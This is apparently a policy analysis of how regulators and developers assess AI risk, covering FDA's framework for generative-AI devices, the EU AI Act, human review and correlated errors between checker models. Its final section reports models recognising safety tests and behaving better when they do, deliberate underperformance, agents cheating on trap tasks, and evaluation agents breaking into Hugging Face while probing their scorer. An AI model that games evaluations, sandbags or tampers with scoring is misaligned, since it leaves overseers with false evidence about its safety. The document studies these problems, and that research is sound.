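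Clinical confirmation also needs a standard for judging open-ended answers. According to WSGR and Innolitics, the candidates in FDA's paper include an established clinical reference, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. FDA also asks whether device makers should sometimes compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

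The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose the blood-pressure app misses 6% of emergencies, while a panel would miss 2% and a median clinician 8%. The app fails against the panel and passes against the median clinician. If most of its users would otherwise have asked nobody, it might do a lot of good even if it missed 10%. A reviewer needs to know who the users are before choosing the comparison, and a context of use would normally include this information.

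### Responses to FDA's proposal

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to the RAPS news article *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position broadly compatible with FDA's approach.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation-model providers, makes the most direct objection to the idea of competence. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it opposes broad claims of "generalized competency" and wants FDA to evaluate particular tasks under a defined intended use, which would avoid implying that a device has human-like abilities.

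The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggests testing whether a device can gather information from patients, recognise when to escalate a case and respond as new information emerges. FDA's elements cover much the same abilities. The two disagree mainly over what a good result entitles the maker to claim. The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because a reader could easily take the word "competent" to mean more than that the device passed ten groups of tests in its intended use.

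Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that many health care provider groups commented and that they want developers to answer for these devices. Accountability is a gap in the comparison with physicians. A doctor who harms patients can lose a licence or be sued, which gives patients some protection in situations the exam did not cover. A device can't be penalized in these ways, so the people who build or use it have to be held responsible.

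Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors.

Lenz finds most of the proposed tests reasonable, but regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation. Lenz's more serious criticism is about the acceptance criteria, which device makers normally derive from the design requirements. FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary, and Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing. Covington notes a related gap, since FDA doesn't state how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk. Reviewers could therefore agree on which tests to use without knowing what results or how much evidence would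 be enough.

Innolitics is much more enthusiastic, partly because a shared exam would give reviewers scores they could compare across devices. The consultancy sells help with this kind of testing, but its argument is good, because under FDA's draft on AI for drugs, reviewers have no common scale for comparing two sponsors' evidence.

### An exam that is easy for people

Competency assessment depends on inferring untested skills from tested ones. When examiners assess doctors, they base this inference on long experience with human beings. Someone who can interpret a difficult scan can almost certainly count the tablets in a photograph, so examiners don't need to test for that.

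Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, which can also get a question right once and wrong the next time. Suppose an exam consists of questions that people find easy, and a model answers 97% of them correctly on a single try. The examiners then ask each question five times in slightly different words, and count it as passed only if all five answers are right.

If a model that scored 97% with one try per question is retested with five, and must get all five right to pass a question, its new score depends on how its errors are distributed. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and no others, it will score 97% again. If its errors are independent from one try to the next, it will score only about 86%, because the extra tries will expose failures on more questions.

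Testers can't treat one correct answer from a medical device as proof of a skill. FDA's robustness element already includes repeated runs and reworded questions, and it would make sense to use them for the other elements too. An app that recognises a stroke in one conversation should have to recognise it in 20 versions of that conversation. This multiplies the number of tests, but a machine can repeat an exam far more cheaply than a doctor can.

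The choice of questions also matters. An exam modelled on medical training would contain few tasks that every candidate can do, but a model may fail unexpectedly at them.

Even a much better exam would not settle which jobs a general-purpose assistant should be tested for. FDA would choose the elements for each device according to its intended use, so its approach deals with devices that have a known job but unpredictable inputs. Because a general-purpose assistant has no single job, its developer would have to decide whether to examine it as a doctor, a lawyer, an electrician or all of them, and what score to require on each exam.

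### Organising evidence by hazard

An assessor can also start from a harm, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, and ask whether the model could help cause it in any use. This removes the need to list the uses. If experts who try hard can't get useful help with a biological weapon from a model, then neither can a student, a drug company or a terrorist. Inability arguments in safety cases for frontier AI work this way.

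The European Union has put a version of this approach into law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. This is close to the context of use in medicines regulation. Under the proposal, a system for ranking job applicants was high-risk because of its purpose, so its provider would have to meet stricter requirements.

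General-purpose models did not fit rules based on intended purpose, because their developers could truthfully say they had no high-risk purpose in mind. Companies that used or built on these models would then have been responsible for models they had not developed and could not inspect. As the models spread, EU legislators added separate rules for them, and the final 2024 AI Act has a chapter on them. The rules on intended purpose remain, and a company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties for that system.

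Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. This makes compulsory some of the disclosure that would be voluntary under FDA's master files, although the two sets of information differ.

Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact because of the models' reach or their possible effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

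The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to examining four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- help with cyberattacks
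- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories also look for other systemic risks their model might pose. For each risk, they work out scenarios in which the harm could happen, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They define tiers of risk in advance, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable, and with what safeguards. They then report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Like a drug sponsor, a signatory has to set its criteria before it sees whether the model meets them.

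FDA and ICH both insist that model risk is a property of a particular use, not of the model itself. The AI Act, by contrast, can require a developer to assess systemic risks because of the amount of computation used in training, however the model is later used.

The two positions are easier to reconcile once it is clear that they deal with different ways of causing harm. In medicines regulation, the danger is that the model's output is wrong and somebody relies on it. With a biological weapon, the danger is that the output is right. A perfectly accurate model would be ideal for Drug A, which needed a model to decide who could safely go home, and could be the worst possible model in the hands of a terrorist. The formula for expected harm used earlier starts with the chance of a model error, so it needs a different form here:

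*expected harm = number of people who try × chance that the model gives decisive help × chance that they then succeed × size of the harm*

The chance of decisive help depends largely on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and both are at least partly properties of the model. The other terms depend on the world around it, so signatories of the code have to consider a model's abilities, tools and safeguards, and how it will reach users. The risk is only partly intrinsic to the model, but an assessor can still learn a good deal about it without a context of use.

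Testers also need different information about a model when they assess dangerous abilities. Users of a medical app depend on the level of performance the model reaches every time. For dangerous abilities, the best the model can ever do matters more, because a patient attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 100 looks unreliable, but 300 independent attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

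Assessment by hazard misses the hazards nobody lists, and it suits rare disasters better than common mistakes. None of the four named risks covers bad advice about drug doses, for example. The compute threshold is only a rough guide to capability, since developers learn to build more capable models with less computation. Once a model acquires a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them.

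### Are the four enough together?

A defender of the substitutes would point out that they can be combined. Companies can assess products with serious uses, such as medical devices, one by one, and restrict a product where a use is too dangerous. A broad exam can cover the remaining unpredictable requests, and hazard assessments can cover disasters that might arise from any use. The uses left over would mostly be everyday tasks, such as drafting a speech, where the user can spot a bad result and discard it. The medicines method itself requires little evidence when a model has little influence on a minor decision. People also rely on doctors and electricians whom nobody has tested on every job, so it would be strange to require a complete list of uses only for AI.

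Some of the leftover uses are serious. Suppose a man asks a general chatbot at night whether his chest pain can wait until morning. He lives alone and will follow its answer, so its influence is high, and a wrong answer could kill him. Nobody may have assessed the chatbot as a medical device, and health questions are within its scope. Its developer may have tested its medical knowledge, but only to a standard the developer chose. One untreated heart attack is also far from a systemic risk as the EU's code defines it. The medicines method would require some of the strongest evidence for this use, but none of the four substitutes guarantees any evidence.

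Each substitute also depends on someone writing a list of products, limits, skills or hazards. If a tester picks 300 skills at random from a list and the model has all of them, the tester can be fairly sure that the model lacks no more than 1% of the skills on the list. The tester learns nothing about skills that aren't on it. A drug sponsor's context of use can be incomplete too, but a reviewer can compare it with the test data and see which patients are missing from the data.

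The substitutes can support narrow claims, for example that one product works for its users or that a model can't help with a particular weapon. The case against them is stronger if the claim is that a general-purpose system is safe. A developer could narrow the gap by searching records of real conversations for uses like the man's question, and giving each its own context of use, acceptance criteria and tests. But it would still find these uses only after people had begun to rely on the system for them.

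## Rating systems that act on their own or serve millions

A sponsor that uses a model in a drug trial decides how much weight the output gets and writes this into the trial's plan. The developer of a public chatbot has no such control, because each user decides how far to rely on an answer. An AI agent may act before anyone has seen its output. An assessor who rates these systems on the two factors used in medicines regulation, model influence and decision consequence, can easily rate both too low.

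### FDA's grid for generative AI devices

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices includes a grid for rating what a device does. One axis shows how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

1. The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for future cardiovascular risk.
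2. It directs someone to act, for example with a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under the supervision of a health professional.
4. It takes action fully autonomously.

The other axis runs from limited to severe harm if someone relies on a wrong output. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

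FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without the word "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversation can start with general information and grow more directive. Testers would therefore have to rate the conversations a chatbot is likely to have.

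Covington calls the grid conceptually similar to the matrix in FDA's draft on AI for drugs. Both have nearly the same consequence axis, but the grid's other axis is independence of action, while the drug matrix uses model influence. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, and reads the independence axis as the probability of harm, since less oversight makes it more likely that a wrong output hurts someone. Covington also points out that FDA does not explain how the regions of the grid relate to the three legal classes of medical device.

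The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but thinks manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also warns of sharp jumps, where a small difference in how a company describes a device leads to a much heavier burden. Companies would then design around the boundaries instead of the risk. FDA could avoid most of this by raising its demands gradually along each axis, which would fit its own view that directiveness is a continuum.

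The Chamber also objects to treating a device as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The Chamber therefore wants the consequence axis to reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including any human reviewer and their qualifications. The example is convincing, but the proposed fix would count the reviewer twice, because supervision already lowers a device's rating on the activity axis. FDA's drug draft avoids this by keeping the two ratings independent.

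### Autonomy and evidential weight

Autonomy and model influence are different, though easy to confuse. Autonomy depends on whether anyone has to agree before an output takes effect, while influence, as the medicines documents define it, depends on what other evidence bears on the decision. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

| | Other evidence can correct the output | The output stands alone |
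|---|---|---|
| Software informs | A risk score that a cardiologist reads alongside a scan | A blood-sugar reading that a patient uses to choose an insulin dose |
| Software acts | An insulin pump that stops if a second sensor disagrees | An agent that starts a treatment based only on its own reading of a scan |

The blood-sugar reading doesn't direct the patient to do anything, yet it determines the dose. WSGR notes that FDA recognises this problem with measurement functions, whose users often can't tell whether a result is right. According to Crowell & Moring, FDA is considering placing such functions higher on the consequence axis. That would raise the overall rating, but for the wrong reason. When the patient can't check a wrong reading, it is more likely to cause harm, but the harm is no more severe. In the expected-harm formula, this affects the chance that an error reaches the decision,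 which influence is meant to capture.

Confusing autonomy with influence can also make a system look safer than it is. A company could move an agent from "fully autonomous" to "supervised" by having a clinician approve each action. If the clinician sees only the agent's own summary, the agent is less autonomous but has almost as much influence as before.

### Whether people catch wrong advice

Sponsors often propose human review to lower a model's influence, but a reviewer who would catch an error when working alone may miss it after seeing the model's answer.

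The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

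More than half of the wrong suggestions led even the most experienced readers to a wrong rating, so an accuracy figure of more than 80% would greatly overstate the protection these readers provide. However, the suggestions were simulated and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

Members of the public have less expertise to rely on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some AI advisers to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

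Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people more often than the one that was always right (48% of the time versus 38%). In another experiment that included feedback, participants relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% versus 65%).

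The questions were hard (students in a preliminary test got only 47% right), and people may resist more on subjects they know. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject, and feedback on health advice may come too late or not at all.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but only partly restored their willingness to admit they didn't know.

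Better explanations may not help people catch a model's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from a model that was right 75% of the time, through interfaces that varied in detail and explanation. Richer interfaces made participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Across all conditions, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, participants would have been right in only 63.9% of trials, compared with 75% for the model alone.

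Studies in real medical practice are more encouraging. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually identified these and made fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. The trial does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

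Part of the difference probably comes from who reviews the output and what else they can see. A cardiologist can compare the model's text with the patient's test results. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A patient alone with a chatbot has the least expertise and the least ability to check the output, so a developer can't treat the user as a safeguard without evidence.

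The evidence has to come from testing people and the model as a team, as FDA's draft on AI for drugs recommends whenever there is a "human in the loop". According to WSGR, FDA also considers the team as a possible unit of analysis in its August paper. A model that performs well alone may not help the people who use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 did well on written cases alone but did not significantly improve the reasoning of doctors who had access to it.

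Testing a model together with its human reviewers takes more cases when the model makes fewer errors. To show that reviewers miss no more than 10% of a model's errors, a tester needs to see them catch about 30 errors without missing any. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases makes 30 errors in about 30,000 cases. The tester can save time by planting errors, but reviewers who see one every few minutes are probably more alert than they would be at work.

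### A second model as a check

Developers can avoid tired reviewers by having a second model check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean identical errors. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The study converts this into an effective number of judges:

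*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)*

For three judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

The same correlation shows what a second model adds as a safety check. If two models each err in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, the second catches 92% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both err in the same case is:

*0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%*

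The second model then shares about 60% of the first one's errors and catches only 40%.

A weaker model may catch more of a leading model's errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller ones with downloadable weights, which were right about 66% of the time. By a similar calculation, a smaller model would catch roughly 55% of a leading model's errors. But it would also flag about a third of the correct answers as wrong, and someone would have to review those false alarms.

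Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Even a different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models for grading answers, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one of the cheaper models.

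Similar training data is a plausible cause, but none of these studies establishes it. Some of the shared errors may instead be mistakes in the reference answers, since three accurate models would all disagree with a wrong reference answer and appear to fail together. The results also come from comparing and grading answers, so a developer would still have to measure how often a particular checker misses a particular agent's dangerous actions.

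### Small risks multiplied by many uses

The medicines rating does not account for how often a model is used. That matters little in a trial with 1,000 participants, where the sponsor and the regulator know roughly how many decisions the model will make, but a public chatbot has no such limit.

| | Drug A trial (invented figures) | Public health chatbot (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 1,000 participants | 10 million consultations a day |
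| Chance of serious harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm | 1 person per trial | 100 people per day |

Each use of the chatbot is 100 times safer than each use of the Drug A model, but with 10 million consultations a day, the chatbot harms 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year. That number of consultations is plausible. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, so 10 million a day would be one consultation per user every ten weeks.

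Systems used at larger scale also need more testing. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 consultations without serious harm would support a claim that the rate of serious harm is no more than 1 in 100,000. The chatbot handles that many consultations in about 43 minutes. To support a claim that it seriously harms no more than one person a day, the developer would need 30 million consultations without serious harm.

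The benefits also grow with the number of users. If people without the chatbot would make worse decisions and three in 100,000 would come to serious harm, the chatbot would prevent 200 such cases a day while causing or failing to prevent 100. A regulator that looked only at the total of 100 might ban a system that was saving lives. The comparison with what people would otherwise do is therefore at least as important as the total, but a rating of one decision leaves out both.

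### One fault that reaches everyone

Two systems can have the same expected harm but very different worst days. Suppose the chatbot harms about 100 people a day and its harmful errors are unrelated to one another. The daily number will then rarely be below 80 or above 120, and the people harmed will live in different places and have different complaints.

Suppose a second chatbot is harmless on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, a fault makes it recommend ten times the right dose of a common medicine, and one consultation in 100 ends in serious harm. The fault seriously harms 100,000 people that day, but the long-run average is still 100 a day. Hospitals might treat the people harmed by the first chatbot without noticing the extra patients, but be overwhelmed by those harmed by the second.

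Human advisers seldom all make the same mistake at once, and a patient who doubts one doctor can ask another. But a user who checks an AI system's answer with a different app may be asking the same foundation model, or one that shares its errors.

People quickly notice a fault that harms all users at once, and the developer can then correct it everywhere. Faults that cause harm slowly are harder to notice. If a chatbot slightly understated a medicine's risk to the kidneys, millions of people could follow its advice for years before anyone connected the advice to their illnesses.

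### Chains of small actions

Agents add another difficulty because harm may come from a series of actions that each look minor. Suppose an agent manages a hospital pharmacy's orders and may change any order by up to 5% without approval. Staff rarely use a certain antidote, so the agent cuts the weekly order by 2%. It repeats the cut every week, and after 35 weeks the order has fallen by half. A patient then arrives whom the hospital can't treat because it has too little of the antidote.

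An assessor who rated each of the 35 changes separately would give every one a low consequence. A pharmacist who had to approve each change would probably have approved them all. The assessor would see the serious risk only by asking about the whole chain, for example whether the hospital will have enough antidote in an emergency. That is a valid question of interest with a high decision consequence. The medicines method can therefore handle chains if someone identifies the right question in advance, which is hard with an agent that chooses its own steps.

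FDA has not settled how to do this. Hall Render reports that the agency is asking how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect acceptance criteria. FDA's proposed competency tests include a checkpoint before irreversible steps. That checkpoint would not have helped the pharmacy, because staff could have reversed any one of the cuts the next day.

### Harm without an agreed upper limit

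The top rating for consequence is "high", which FDA already gives to Drug A, where a single mistake could kill one person. An epidemic that began with a model's help could kill millions, but it would also be rated "high" because the scale goes no higher. Every capable general-purpose model is therefore rated "high" for its worst use.

Only influence then separates one case from another. For misuse, influence has to mean how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and this can be hard to rate. Suppose 100 people try to make a weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. The model's influence could be rated as high because it triples each person's chance of success, but a developer might rate it as low because 9,997 of every 10,000 attempts would still fail. Across all 100 people, the chance of at least one success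 rises from about 1% to about 3%.

Even a numerical estimate of expected harm can depend on the largest death toll the assessor considers. Suppose an event with at least 10,000 deaths is a tenth as likely as one with at least 1,000, and so on for each further tenfold increase. Each tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, then adds about the same amount to the expected harm. An assessor who stops at a million deaths counts three ranges, while one who continues to a billion counts six and gets about twice the total.

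If the probability only halves with each tenfold increase in harm, each range contributes five times as much expected harm as the one before. The largest range, where the assessor has the least evidence, then accounts for about 80% of the total.

Safety engineers can partly avoid this by limiting the probability that harm reaches a threshold. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Assessors then don't have to agree on how bad the worst case is. But a single threshold doesn't distinguish a thousand deaths from a billion, so they may want several, with lower limits on probability for the larger ones.

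### Totals, permissions and estimates

A developer could address scale by limiting the total harm across all deployments, much as US bank regulators advise banks to look at risk across all their models. If the limit were ten seriously harmed people a day, the chatbot with 10 million daily consultations could seriously harm no more than 1 person per million consultations. Showing this would take about 3 million test consultations with no serious harm. If the chatbot's use doubled, the permitted rate would halve and the test would have to be twice as large. Neither FDA's matrix nor its grid ensures that the evidence required grows with the number of users in this way.

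The totals are harder to calculate when many companies use the same model, because the companies would have to pool their figures. They would also have to do so to spot a rare fault in the model. Nobody can reliably pool figures for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

For agents, limits on permissions are more direct. The hospital could forbid the agent from cutting any antidote order to more than 10% below its level at the start of the year, even through a series of small cuts. Ordinary software could enforce the rule, so it would hold even if the agent's judgement were poor. Such limits reduce the consequence of an error without anyone having to predict it. But they also make an agent less useful, and they do little to prevent harm from a chatbot when that harm comes only from people acting on its advice.

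Assessors can also replace the ratings with probability ranges, as Krisper recommends for risk matrices. If the developer believes that between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's consultations cause serious harm, then 10 million consultations a day would seriously harm between 10 and 1,000 people. That range is wide, so a reviewer would probably want better evidence about the rate before deciding.

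Estimates of the probability of catastrophic misuse will often rest on expert judgement and may differ by a factor of 1,000. They can still help in choosing between safeguards, since two experts who disagree about the overall probability may agree that one safeguard would stop half of all attempts and another would stop hardly any. The estimates help much less in deciding whether to release the model, because that decision depends on the overall probability.

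## When the system may recognise a test

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. The medicines method depends on it too, but no one has had to state it. Drug companies often use pharmacokinetic models, which predict drug levels in the body. Given a dose and a patient's weight, such a model returns the same number, right or wrong, whether the patient is real or an engineer made up the case to check the software.

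A language model receives much more than a dose and a weight, including the wording of a request, the names of files and cues about the task's purpose. These can differ between a test and real use, and the model's behaviour may depend on them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls it a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks that behaviour in a test is a reliable guide to behaviour in deployment.

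Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". It need not involve any plan to deceive, since a model could have learned to be more careful when a prompt looks like an exam question.

### Why more tests do not help

If a system can recognise tests, the failure rate that testers measure is a mixture of two rates:

*measured failure rate = share of tests recognised × failure rate when recognised + share not recognised × failure rate when not recognised*

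Suppose an AI agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. Suppose also that it never mistakes real work for a test. The table shows how many failures a tester should expect.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Failures in 3,000 tests | Failures in 300,000 tests | Failure rate the tester would estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 |
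| 90% | 3 | 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 0 | 0 | Close to zero |

In the third row, the agent has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. The tester would then use the 3/*n* rule to put the agent's failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, when the real rate is ten times as high. With 300,000 tests, the tester would find about 30 failures and become more confident in an estimate that is one-hundredth of the real rate.

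More tests of the same kind give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests, but they do not reduce the gap between its behaviour in tests and in use. In V&V 40's terms, this is a problem of applicability rather than sample size, so solving it takes a different kind of evidence.

### How well models recognise tests

Models recognise most current tests easily. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks that it was being tested for alignment.

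| Source of the record | Labelled a test when asked | Remarked on an alignment test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) | 100% | 1.20% |
| Competition mathematics | 99.93% | 0% |

The model seems to have relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It was also given the whole record and asked a direct question, so these figures measure what it can detect, not what affects its behaviour during a task. But they show that a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching the reasoning text can miss most cases.

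Other researchers look for recognition inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked to some degree in all six models it studied. At the best point in each model, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

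Models also seem to recognise tests more often as they improve. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by OpenAI, reports that the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant only to improve its capabilities. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report published with the model) describes such remarks as significantly more common than in earlier models. Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

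Some evaluators have already decided that they can't rely on certain results. One of Anthropic's test suites gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave the model's strong recognition of tests as one reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment.

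### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition matters for assurance only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers can check this by dampening the internal features associated with recognition and repeating the test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic dampened features for "fake or suspicious content", the model remarked much less often on being tested and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the scenario looking artificial, although dampening a feature may also disrupt the model in other ways.

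A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a trap task (one with a tempting opportunity to cheat), with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used the one line that seemed most likely to have an effect. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other trap tasks but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. A low cheating rate on trap tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

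OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Agents did better when told the true objective and worse when told a false one. For example, an agent might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work because it takes the warning as a test of its persistence.

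If these results hold up, a regulator can't correct for test recognition by assuming every system is somewhat worse than it looks. The size and direction of the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use would have to be measured for each model.

Other experiments found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them. Knecht and colleagues found that this had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic likewise saw only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues, however, found that it changed how often models took covert actions. The studies cover different models and kinds of behaviour, so both results may be right.

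A model may also respond to what a test will be used for. OpenAI's post on metagaming describes a test for deliberate underperformance in which a model learns that scoring too well will prevent its deployment. In this test, o3 misbehaved in 1.7% of runs late in capability training and in 10.8% at release. This is a problem for safety cases that rely on a model's inability to do harm, because a developer would count a low score on a dangerous task as evidence of safety.

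### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had made contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that the designers had unintentionally made impossible.

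METR, an independent evaluator, had only six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR states that the text notes every redaction important to its conclusions. METR's finding about motive is therefore a judgement based on a very large and incomplete record.

The agents in this incident recognised the benchmark they were working on and also tried to influence the result. They were wrong about part of the scoring, much as the agents in Hsu and Arnesen's study were often wrong about a test's objective. A pharmacokinetic model can't investigate the people who assess it. For an agent with access to tools, the scoring system is part of the environment it acts in, so the evaluator has to protect that system and check it for interference before using the score as evidence.

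### What ordinary tests still catch

Many failures do not depend on whether a model recognises a test. A chatbot that doesn't know two drugs interact can't work out the answer just by recognising an exam question. Similarly, GPT-5.2 still had to solve competition mathematics problems, even though it could identify almost all of them as tests.

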